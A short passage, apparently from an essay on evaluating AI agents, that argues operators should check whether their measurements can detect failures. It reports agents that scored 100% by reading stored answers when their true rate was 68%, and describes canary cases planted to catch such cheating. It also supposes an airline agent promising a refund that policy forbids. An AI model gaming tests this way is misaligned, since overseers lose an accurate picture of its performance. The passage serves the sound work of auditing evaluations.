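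These weaknesses are reasons to report what the assertions don't cover, but they don't justify leaving the same rules to the prompt. An operator can also test whether its measurements would detect a failure. Wahi found agents that scored 100% by reading stored answers when their true rate was 68%, and now plants "canary" cases that no agent can pass without cheating, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The airline could similarly add recorded runs in which the agent promises a refund the policy forbids but never calls a tool. If the weekly report still shows zero violations, the airline's checks don't cover the agent's replies.
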